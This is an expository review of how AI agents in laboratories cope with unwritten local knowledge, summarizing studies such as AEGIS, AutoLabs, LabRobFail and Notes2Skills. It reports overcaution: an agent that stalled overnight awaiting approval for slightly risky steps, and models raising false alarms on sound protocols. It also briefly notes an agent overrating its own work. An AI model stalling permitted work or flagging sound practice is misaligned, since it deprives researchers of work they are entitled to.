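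Even so, Claude learned much of what it needed from the instruments. QuEra's earlier program, which noze describes as reproducing a person's bench work step by step, worked only 58% of the time. Claude's program instead uses the readings to decide which controls to adjust. Perhaps the earlier program copied the expert's steps without capturing how the expert decided when to take them.

Claude then tuned twelve linked controls that affect the laser's stability, a job that specialists do by eye. QuEra compared the result with an experienced specialist's tuning, using an instrument Claude had not used. The two were equally good over most of the range, but Claude's tuning suppressed a source of noise about a thousandfold that the specialist's tuning had left. The specialist had no reason to notice this noise because it did not appear on the instruments people normally watch.

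The result is good evidence that an agent can learn a practical skill without anyone putting it into words. But it comes from the company's own account, and the conditions were unusually favourable. The agent could measure the laser after every change and reverse a bad setting, and it tried about 12,500 settings. The Glasgow physicists, by contrast, might need days of adjustments before they could trust a single sapphire measurement.

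#### Hardware faults and waiting for permission

noze also reports two weaknesses. Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware, because it understood the equipment through its programs and not as a physical object. It also often stopped to wait for a person's approval before doing anything even slightly risky, so some experiments stood idle all night. QuEra's article mentions neither problem. The two accounts also disagree about how long the earlier program took to write, which was several months according to noze and two to three weeks according to QuEra, so noze's other details call for some caution.

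If the report is right, the agent that waited all night was too cautious, whereas the EOS agent assumed too much. QuEra's team reportedly preferred that to too little caution. But an experienced colleague would probably have known which actions needed approval. Laboratories often leave such rules unwritten, and an agent that doesn't know them can only guess how careful to be.

Google's *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (August 2026) may provide further evidence that models can cope with unusual equipment. It reportedly describes growing three materials at the first attempt on a home-built furnace, which is an interesting test because no published manual covers its peculiarities. The result is stronger evidence that models can notice missing local knowledge if the model worked out which peculiarities mattered than if its users described them beforehand.

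### Failures without an error message

The foam at Genentech caused an error, but in a silent failure the run finishes normally and the result is wrong. Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that silent failures are especially harmful in a laboratory that uses each result to choose its next experiment, because the bad data affect every later choice. Their system looks for two causes: mistakes in the written protocol and physical failures during the run.

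#### Mistakes in the protocol

The first part of AEGIS gives a language model a protocol and 22 rules of good practice. One rule requires a fresh pipette tip where a used one could contaminate a control sample. A robot will follow a protocol that breaks such a rule and report no problem.

Setty and colleagues tested five models on 24 protocols. They had planted one mistake in each of 13 protocols and taken the other 11 from the robot manufacturer's tutorials and library. Two of the tutorials turned out to contain a real mistake of their own, which left nine correct protocols. Every model found all 13 planted mistakes, with or without the rules. The rules mainly reduced false alarms:

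| Model | False alarms with the rules | False alarms without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1 | 6 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 |

Without the rules, most models objected to nearly every correct protocol. They knew enough about laboratory work to suspect mistakes but didn't know which departures from the usual pattern were acceptable. Even with the rules, Claude Opus 4 still objected to a protocol that changed pipette tips in an unusual but safe way. An agent new to a laboratory could easily object to a sound local practice in the same way.

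The mistakes planted in Setty and colleagues' test broke widely known rules, which the models could have learned from public text. For local conventions, the test therefore doesn't support their conclusion that a model with incomplete rules will be too cautious instead of missing mistakes. When Tian and colleagues withheld conventions that nobody could have derived from general knowledge, their agent failed every time. A model that hasn't been given such a convention may find nothing wrong with a protocol that breaks it.

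#### Failures during the run

A correct protocol can still fail if, for example, a pipette doesn't release all its liquid. Expensive laboratory robots detect this with pressure sensors, but the inexpensive robot in this study has none, so the second part of AEGIS monitors the pipette with a camera. A statistical model of normal pipetting detected 23 of 36 planted failures and wrongly flagged six of ten normal transfers. It detected only one of six air bubbles.

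In live runs, a language model that could interpret images checked the camera pictures. When it examined every transfer, it caught all five cases in which the pipette retained some red dye and all five with yellow dye, but only one of five with water, which is almost invisible in a clear tip viewed from the side. Its confidence was high for the dyes and low or moderate for water, so in this small test confidence was a useful sign of whether the model could see well enough to judge. However, its confidence would not reveal a laboratory's unwritten rule about what to look for.

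*LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detection on a much larger scale, with over 20,000 recorded runs of robot arms in simulated chemistry laboratories. The failures included dropped objects, skipped steps and a stirring rod that never properly entered the beaker. Seven general-purpose models were shown a series of pictures from each run and asked whether anything had gone wrong. They were right 47% to 60% of the time, little better than guessing. GPT-5.4 scored 52% and identified when the failure happened in only 16% of cases.

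Many of these failures would have been obvious to someone watching, so the poor scores probably reflect trouble interpreting the pictures more than missing local knowledge. An agent has to recognize visible events, such as the robot dropping the beaker, before it can notice that a result breaks a local convention.

The researchers also trained a model specifically for this work. In familiar settings it detected failures with 91% accuracy, compared with 60% for the general model it was built from. When both the objects and the surroundings were new, its accuracy fell to 71%, while the general model reached 63%. Much of what it learned therefore seems specific to the laboratories it was trained on, so a developer could not rely on its original score in a new laboratory.

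#### Deciding whether an experiment worked

An agent may catch a silent failure if it has a clear criterion for judging the result. In a trial of Anthropic's standard at Carnegie Mellon University, the measurements from one run should have followed a known type of curve but fitted it poorly. noze reports that the agent discarded the samples and repeated the run over a different range without being told to.

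Sometimes the standard itself is in dispute. Setty and colleagues cite results from the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, as a reminder that a robot can complete its work without the experiment succeeding. The lab's 2023 paper in *Nature* originally reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds, but chemists have also questioned those 41 successes. Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

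They gave two main reasons. The automated analysis of the X-ray measurements, which show how atoms are arranged in a sample, was not reliable enough to identify the products. The predictions also assumed that each element would occupy its own positions in the crystal, but different elements often share positions, so a product that seems new may be a known material.

The A-Lab used models trained on published papers to suggest recipes, but it did not rely on a language model to judge the products, so the dispute isn't evidence about what agents notice. It does show that a laboratory can record a success that specialists reject. Solid-state chemists had published a great deal about shared positions, so the critics' knowledge was neither local to one group nor unwritten, but the software had no step that used it to question a result. An agent that accepted the laboratory's own verdicts would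 have learned the same mistakes.

### Asking someone who may not know

An agent's question helps only if the person knows the answer. *AutoLabs* (2025) presents a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a description of an experiment into instructions for a large liquid-handling robot. One of its agents clarifies the request with the user. The researchers tested the system with two older models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, on five experiments ranging from simple calibration samples to work with several sets of vials and timed steps.

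The researchers first ran the system without people, answering every question it asked with "Please use your best judgment and proceed". This let them compare 20 versions of the system, running each ten times, but the system could not get an answer even when it noticed a gap in its knowledge. The runs therefore showed how well it guessed, but not how well it would have done with the information it asked for.

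In two of the experiments in *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), the system often left out steps such as stirring or returning the samples to room temperature. The paper attributes this to the system's instructions, which gave incomplete details about the robot, including the suitable ranges for some settings. Adding records of three similar past experiments helped in some cases. For the most complex experiment, one version's score for such steps rose from 0.49 to 0.63, where 1 would mean including every correct step and no others. But the paper reports that past records made another version worse, because some of them were irrelevant or contained conflicting instructions. An agent without local knowledge may have trouble deciding which of a laboratory's earlier experiments to imitate.

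Next, three data scientists and software engineers with little knowledge of chemistry answered the system's questions. They were told not to volunteer corrections. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the results were less accurate than when the system had used its own judgement. *AutoLabs* suggests that unclear answers misled the system. The finding is tentative because only three people took part, but it is plausible, since a newcomer's guess about how a laboratory works may be no better than the model's, and the model may give it more weight. An evaluation that rewards an agent for asking would give the system full credit for these questions.

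Answers from an engineer who knew the robot well improved most of the results. The engineer also saw some signs that the system noticed gaps in its knowledge. It asked about the physical state of the starting materials, and it marked in its results table that it had left density out of a calculation. A user without the engineer's background might have overlooked that mark.

Yet the engineer missed several of the system's mistakes, including omitted stirring commands and an unnecessary delay that made the timers useless. *AutoLabs* suggests that experts focus on the chemicals and easily overlook such routine steps. They may leave these steps out of their descriptions of an experiment for the same reason. For example, the system failed to cool the samples after the most complex experiment because the request had not mentioned cooling. Someone who does this work regularly might well think cooling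 too obvious to mention, and would then have little reason to look for it when checking the instructions.

The engineer concluded that the system's reliability depends heavily on how detailed the request is, and recommended giving it each instrument's written operating procedures, which would supply whatever knowledge they contain. According to Rock-Torcivia, the researchers tested the system in one laboratory with one instrument, and the robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments. Some gaps in the other three may therefore have gone unnoticed.

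### What scientists expect agents to lack

In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people who do hands-on scientific work how they use AI and what discourages them from using it more. Their fields included nuclear fusion, biochemistry and the study of primates. Most used AI for computer tasks such as programming, but used it much less at the bench or in the field. They gave three main reasons: the consequences of mistakes were too serious, it was hard to use a phone or computer where they worked, and they didn't think AI could match people's tacit knowledge.

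The examples of tacit knowledge vary widely. A researcher who studies a group of about 15 chimpanzees can tell them apart by sight, while others cannot. This is a trained perceptual skill, partly somatic in Collins's terms. A roboticist working with a robot in the desert could not get useful help from ChatGPT because she couldn't describe in words how the robot moved. She might have been able to show ChatGPT a video, so the difficulty may have been more with communicating in text than with what a model could understand.

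A biochemist said that AI could not plan a whole experiment because it didn't know how work moved between the rooms and equipment in her laboratory. Collins would call most of this relational knowledge, because the biochemist could explain the layout and the order of work if she took the time. A fusion scientist at a company said of his workplace, "There's a lot of tribal knowledge." He also described judging whether a measurement was good enough to keep, which may be harder to write down because there isn't always a clear right answer.

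Hou and colleagues argue that unwritten knowledge cannot, by definition, be in the training data of a model that learns from text. Like Collins and Thorne, they overlook the signs of unwritten knowledge that people leave in text. Their argument holds better for the biochemist's laboratory, which few people have written about, than for skills that thousands of people share.

The interviews also include cases where a model's general knowledge was enough. A psychologist nearly cancelled a day of experiments because of a problem with a computer's graphics card, then worked through the possible causes with ChatGPT. The primate researcher asked it which tools to use when building equipment in the field. Manufacturers and hobbyists have written at length about graphics cards and tools such as saw blades, so neither person needed the model to know about their laboratory.

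These interviews report what scientists believe about models and don't test what the models can do. The group was small, and most were early in their careers. Some had hardly used AI, and those who talked about its limits were mostly thinking of chatbots, not agents connected to laboratory equipment. The interviews are better evidence of which parts of their work the scientists have never written down, though they could name only the parts they were aware of.

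Most of them wanted an assistant that stayed in the background until someone asked it for help, though some made an exception for serious mistakes that were about to happen. This is understandable, since an interruption can ruin delicate work. But such an assistant cannot ask about an unfamiliar practice when it sees one, and it could use the exception only if it recognized that a mistake was serious.

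## Recording, interviewing and asking as ways to supply what is missing

An agent that overlooks a convention won't ask about it, so people may have to supply the knowledge without being asked. Researchers have tried recording more of the work, interviewing the people who do it, and having models infer unspoken rules from examples. Most of these approaches work better for things people could explain if asked than for things they do without knowing that they matter.

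### Reporting how hard an experiment was

The simplest approach is Collins's proposal that scientists report how hard an experiment was, which would add only a few lines to a paper.

Someone who keeps failing to repeat a result can give up, try again, arrange a visit or announce that the result can't be confirmed. The best choice depends on whether the failures come from bad luck, a missing trick or a mistaken claim, and they can't tell which from the failures alone. Collins compares them to people who believe that learning to ride a bicycle takes one minute, and who would fall off for a few minutes and conclude that nobody could ride. He adds that some skills, like golf, stay difficult even after a first success. The Glasgow group learned from Checkhov that measuring Q was such a skill.

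His made-up report, with 165 runs before the first success and about seven for each new sample, shows how the figures would help. Suppose people who have mastered the technique succeed in one run out of seven, and each run is independent. They would fail five times in a row 46% of the time, so a newcomer with five failures may just be unlucky. They would fail 20 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so a newcomer with 20 failures probably lacks something. But 20 failures would be no reason to doubt the result, because its discoverers failed many more times before they first succeeded.

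This proposal can help even with unrecognized knowledge, because scientists can count their runs without knowing why the successful ones worked. If laser builders had reported that building a second laser took them a few days, a group that had failed for months could have inferred that it was missing something, though not that the problem was the length of a lead.

Reporting how difficult a procedure is doesn't help a newcomer who can't recognize failure. Bissell's laboratory and its Boston partner both got plausible results, so neither would have compared its number of failed attempts with the other's. Likewise, an agent whose program runs smoothly on a wrong assumption would see no sign that it had failed.

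#### Records that research agents produce

Computer scientists who work with a coding agent may be able to produce such reports with little effort. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes software that runs in the background and turns a researcher's conversations with the agent into a structured record of design choices, failed experiments and rules of thumb. The software labels each entry as coming from the person or the AI.

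The paper's claim that these conversations already contain the full course of the research as text is doubtful, even for work done at a computer. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a research system for simulated four-legged robots, in which one agent stands in for a particular researcher's judgement. The system stores every consultation with that agent, but not the researchers' conversations with collaborators elsewhere or the interviews they used to build the agent's profile. In a laboratory with physical experiments, even more of the work would go unlogged.

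### Notebooks and the author's certainty

Laboratory notebooks record much that published papers leave out, but they mix observations with doubts and passing ideas. *Notes2Skills* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two mistakes an agent can make when reading them. It may treat a doubt, such as "I am not sure the second read is reliable", as a decision to discard the data, or it may treat a firm instruction to cut off part of a recording as only an opinion.

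Their system turns notebooks into instructions for agents while keeping track of how certain the author was:

1. A language model reads each passage and decides whether it should affect later work. If so, the model labels the kind of instruction and marks it as a fact, a judgement or a suggestion. "Fact" means only that the author stated it without hedging.
2. An ordinary program copies each instruction into a file, with its labels and the original words.
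3. An agent uses the file to decide what to do with the data. A fact can justify a strong action such as discarding a recording, a judgement normally leads the agent to keep the data for a person to review, and a suggestion is only advice. Another program checks strong actions against the instrument's readings.

Liu and colleagues tested the first step on passages from informal notebooks, public online notebooks and published protocols. The best combination of model and prompt got every label right for 52% of the passages. The second step preserved all 149 instructions, which is expected because the program copies them.

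They then tested the complete system on 48 recordings from three sessions with a nanopore, a tiny hole used to detect molecules by changes in an electric current. The agent had to decide whether to keep, review, shorten or discard each recording, or raise the threshold for detecting events in it. Most recordings in sessions A and B needed review, while the notes for session C were mostly firm. The table gives the number of correct decisions. The last row, calculated from the published scores, shows what a fixed rule would have achieved.

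| Basis for the decision | Session A (17 recordings) | Session B (22 recordings) | Session C (9 recordings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw notes | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Simple list of actions | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Notes2Skills, labels from people | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| Notes2Skills, labels from a model | 14 | 15 | 2 |
| Sending everything for review | 14 | 20 | 4 |

With labels from people, the system made 44 correct decisions, compared with 17 from raw notes. This gain can't be attributed to the certainty labels alone, because the full system also gave the agent more cautious instructions and checked its decisions. With labels from a model, it made only 31 correct decisions, fewer than the 38 from sending everything for review. The model had often identified instructions in notes that contained none. The method therefore still depended on people to read the notebooks.

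Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot recover expertise the scientist never recorded. Local conventions are a further difficulty because people write them down without hesitation. In an invented example, a notebook says "incubate 1 h RT", and its author means the rocking table. The system would probably skip the instruction as a routine step or label it a fact. The author was certain about the rocking table, but an agent that read "RT" as room temperature could take the label as support for its mistake.

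### Recording work on video

A camera captures things a scientist would not think to write in a notebook. Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann (2025), in *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice*, tried using video in a German laboratory that studies proteins. A researcher films a procedure while explaining it, and a model turns the video and speech into a written protocol within minutes. People who compared ten of these protocols with the laboratory's established ones rated them 4.1 out of 5 on average.

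Another agent compares later videos with a protocol and reports mistakes. To test it, a scientist made 70 deliberate mistakes in 28 filmed experiments. The agent found 74% of them, but only 41% of its warnings concerned real mistakes. It detected 91% of omitted steps but 53% of steps the scientist performed wrongly. This difference matters because much ostensive knowledge, such as how much grease to leave on a thread, concerns how to perform a step. The agent had trouble with exact positions and quick movements, since it received only one frame per second.

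A video of a working TEA laser would have shown the capacitor close to the electrode, even if the builder never mentioned it. A model would still have needed a reason to pick that detail out from everything else in view. The test by Skowronek and colleagues does not show whether a model could do this, because its standard was the laboratory's own protocols, and a habit missing from those would not have counted. They also tested the system only in the laboratory where they developed it.

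### Interviewing the people who know

Interviews suit relational knowledge, which people can explain once they see the need. But *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (2019) cites research in which medical experts explaining a procedure typically omitted about 70% of the important decisions. Cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer takes an expert through a task in detail, can reduce these omissions. In surgery, it yielded an average of 22% more steps than unprompted teaching did. If both figures applied to a task with 100 decisions, experts would describe about 37 instead of 30.

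Examples can prompt experts to mention things that a general question would not. For *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (2026), researchers interviewed two experts, one in simulation software and one in data visualization, asking them direct questions and discussing sample tasks. But experts who do not know that something matters may not mention it even when discussing an example.

Language models can also conduct interviews, but they need to know what to ask. *From Chat to Interview* (2026), a paper on interviews about what new software should do, reports that models in free conversation often struggle to uncover unstated requirements and ask generic early questions. It proposes guiding the model with a structured account of how experienced interviewers work.

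#### Finding the right employee

A company's knowledge may be scattered among its employees. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that reconstructs the description of a data table by questioning employees. It starts with junior staff to avoid burdening their managers. After each reply, it revises its description, scores it, lists what is missing and decides whether to keep questioning that employee or talk to someone else. If an employee names a colleague who may know more, the agent questions that colleague next.

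The researchers ran 864 simulations in made-up companies of 20 to 200 people, with GPT-4o mini playing every employee. One employee began with all the facts about the table, and these facts then spread through the company much as a disease spreads between people. The agent often wrote a good description without reaching that employee.

In 94.9% of the simulations, the final description mentioned every column of the table. This is a low standard, since the agent knew the column names from the start. Another model rated the descriptions 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.65 for coherence. The agent also somewhat overrated its own descriptions, giving them an average of 7.4 out of 10, which fell to 6.7 when the evaluation included the true description.

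The simulations are a reasonable test of whether the agent can find scattered facts, but a weak test of whether it can draw out tacit knowledge. Each simulated employee had a written list of what it knew, so none could do something important without being aware of it, or have a skill it couldn't put into words. Zuin and colleagues say they are trying the agent with real employees at their company, Kunumi, and that early results show better documentation, but they give no figures.

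### Inferring rules from what experts do

A model can avoid the limits of an interview by studying the experts' behaviour. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring. They gave GPT-4o a set of 320 short conversations in which a young student had made a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. They asked the model to state how the experts decided what to say, and it produced a list of steps.

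The researchers compared this list with a three-step framework that an earlier team had built from interviews with four expert tutors. They recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics and gave each group different guidance or none. The 456 people in the analysis each replied to five student mistakes, and GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts'.

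| Guidance given to novices | Gap between experts and novices |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Model's steps, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
| Model's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Model's steps from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

Novices with the unrestricted list scored about as well as the experts, and significantly better than those with the interview framework. They scored higher than the framework group mainly on caring, with no clear difference in usefulness. The model's second step was to acknowledge the student's effort, which a novice can easily do by starting with "Good try".

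The study's title claims too much. The experts could already put encouragement into words, since their framework lists "Encourage the student" as an option. The model mainly made encouragement more prominent and gave novices an instruction they could follow. This is closer to mismatched salience than to knowledge that experts cannot express. When Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write the replies, general advice from a college's tutor-training page did about as well overall as the model's list. Replies based on the general advice scored higher for caring but lower for usefulness, so the model did learn something specific to mathematics from the conversations.

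Eight experienced tutors also scored a sample of the replies. Their scores agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (correlation 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). An older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, gained nothing from the conversations. The experiment covered only one subject and tested people immediately after they read the guidance.

The method could in principle uncover unrecognized knowledge, because the expert doesn't have to know which habits matter. The conversations contained novice and expert replies to the same mistake, which allowed the model to compare them. Few laboratories have records of an insider and an outsider performing the same step. Even if they did, a scientist's written record may omit the relevant detail, such as where the capacitor stood, whereas a tutoring transcript contains the tutor's entire reply.

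### Correcting an agent's mistakes

An agent's mistakes can prompt people to explain things they had never thought to record. *What the Records Don't Carry*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes how this happened in a biomaterials and bioengineering laboratory where researchers had worked with AI systems based on language models for a sustained period. The files they gave the systems did not convey the judgement they had gained by handling materials, and the systems' output lacked reasoning that trained researchers apply by default.

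According to the paper, the AI filled these gaps without recognizing them, and only the researchers could evaluate the result. While correcting it, they brought out judgement and reasoning that had been "invisible to both sides". They therefore argue that researchers and AI should adapt to each other, with researchers learning to record more and AI learning to recognize what the records leave out.

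This is one laboratory's account of its own experience, written in support of a position. It is good evidence that correcting an AI can reveal knowledge that a laboratory has not recorded, but it can't establish how often this happens or whether an interview would have revealed the same things. The researchers are also the only source for what they had failed to notice before. Their claim that an AI system that relies on papers and databases cannot tell what is missing from them is too strong as a general rule. For example, the agent for the Experiment Orchestration System noticed that a scientist had not said what to optimize.

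The process they describe is nonetheless plausible, especially for mismatched salience. The researcher doesn't have to guess what the AI needs to know, because a wrong answer draws attention to it. The Glasgow group similarly discovered, by watching Checkhov, differences that neither side had thought to discuss.

But this only works if somebody notices the mistake. The engineer who checked AutoLabs' instructions didn't notice that stirring commands were missing, though he knew the robot well. Unrecognized knowledge is even harder to bring out this way. If an agent had proposed a different stirring speed to Bissell's laboratory before the dispute with Boston, nobody there would have had a reason to object.

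### When to ask, and what it costs

An agent that asks a good question can save an expert from explaining everything in advance. But the agent needs a reason to ask, and it has none when a word looks familiar or a program runs. Developers can instead deliver knowledge automatically, as PRAXIS does when an agent opens a piece of code and as a hardware driver's notes do when the agent connects to a device. Automatic delivery helps only with knowledge that someone has already identified. Telling an agent to ask more often can delay work. QuEra's agent, for example, reportedly left experiments idle overnight while it waited for approval.

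Thorough interviews take a lot of experts' time. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (2026), guidance from two surgical societies, recommends cognitive task analysis, which should take about three to six months and typically involves more than 15 experts. An agent could do the interviewing, but people would still have to answer. In Zuin and colleagues' simulated companies of 200 employees, the agent made an average of 36 contacts, some with the same person. If each contact took ten minutes, documenting one table would take six hours of staff time.

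Recording can be cheaper. Skowronek and colleagues' system produced each laboratory note from a video in just over two minutes, for less than a dollar. But more than half of its warnings were false, so someone who knew the procedure would have to check them. Liu and colleagues needed sustained help from senior researchers at two institutions to prepare and judge their notebook data. Cho and colleagues' model needed no interviews, but only because expert tutors had already written replies to hundreds of students' mistakes.
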